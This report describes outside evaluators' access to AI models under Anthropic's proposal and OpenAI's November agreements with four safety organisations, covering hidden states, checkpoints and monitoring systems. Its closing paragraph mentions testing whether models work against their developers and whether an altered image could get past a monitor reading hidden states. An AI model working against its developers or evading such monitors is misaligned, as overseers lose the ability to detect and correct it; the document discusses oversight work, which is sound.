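In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess models and training, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. The term "employee-like" leaves it unclear whether evaluators would have access to hidden states, since only some employees work with them.

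OpenAI's first agreements, signed on 16 November, are more specific. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the terms for four organisations. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will "analyze model internals", which almost certainly includes hidden states. It will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, but it will also publish findings.

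Apollo Research, METR and Transluce will get access to model checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. Running a checkpoint with their own code would let them read the hidden states at every layer, but if they can only request answers from it, they will have black-box access to an unreleased model. The terms for METR mention "sampling" checkpoints, which suggests black-box access.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors may also receive source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Such access could be as useful as the hidden states to someone checking a monitor.

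Critics say the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors have very narrow scopes and no access to OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

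The published scopes cover whether models work against their developers and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors would detect this. They don't include testing whether an altered image can get past a monitor that reads hidden states. To run that test, an outside team would still have to negotiate access to the monitor, its threshold and the model it monitors.
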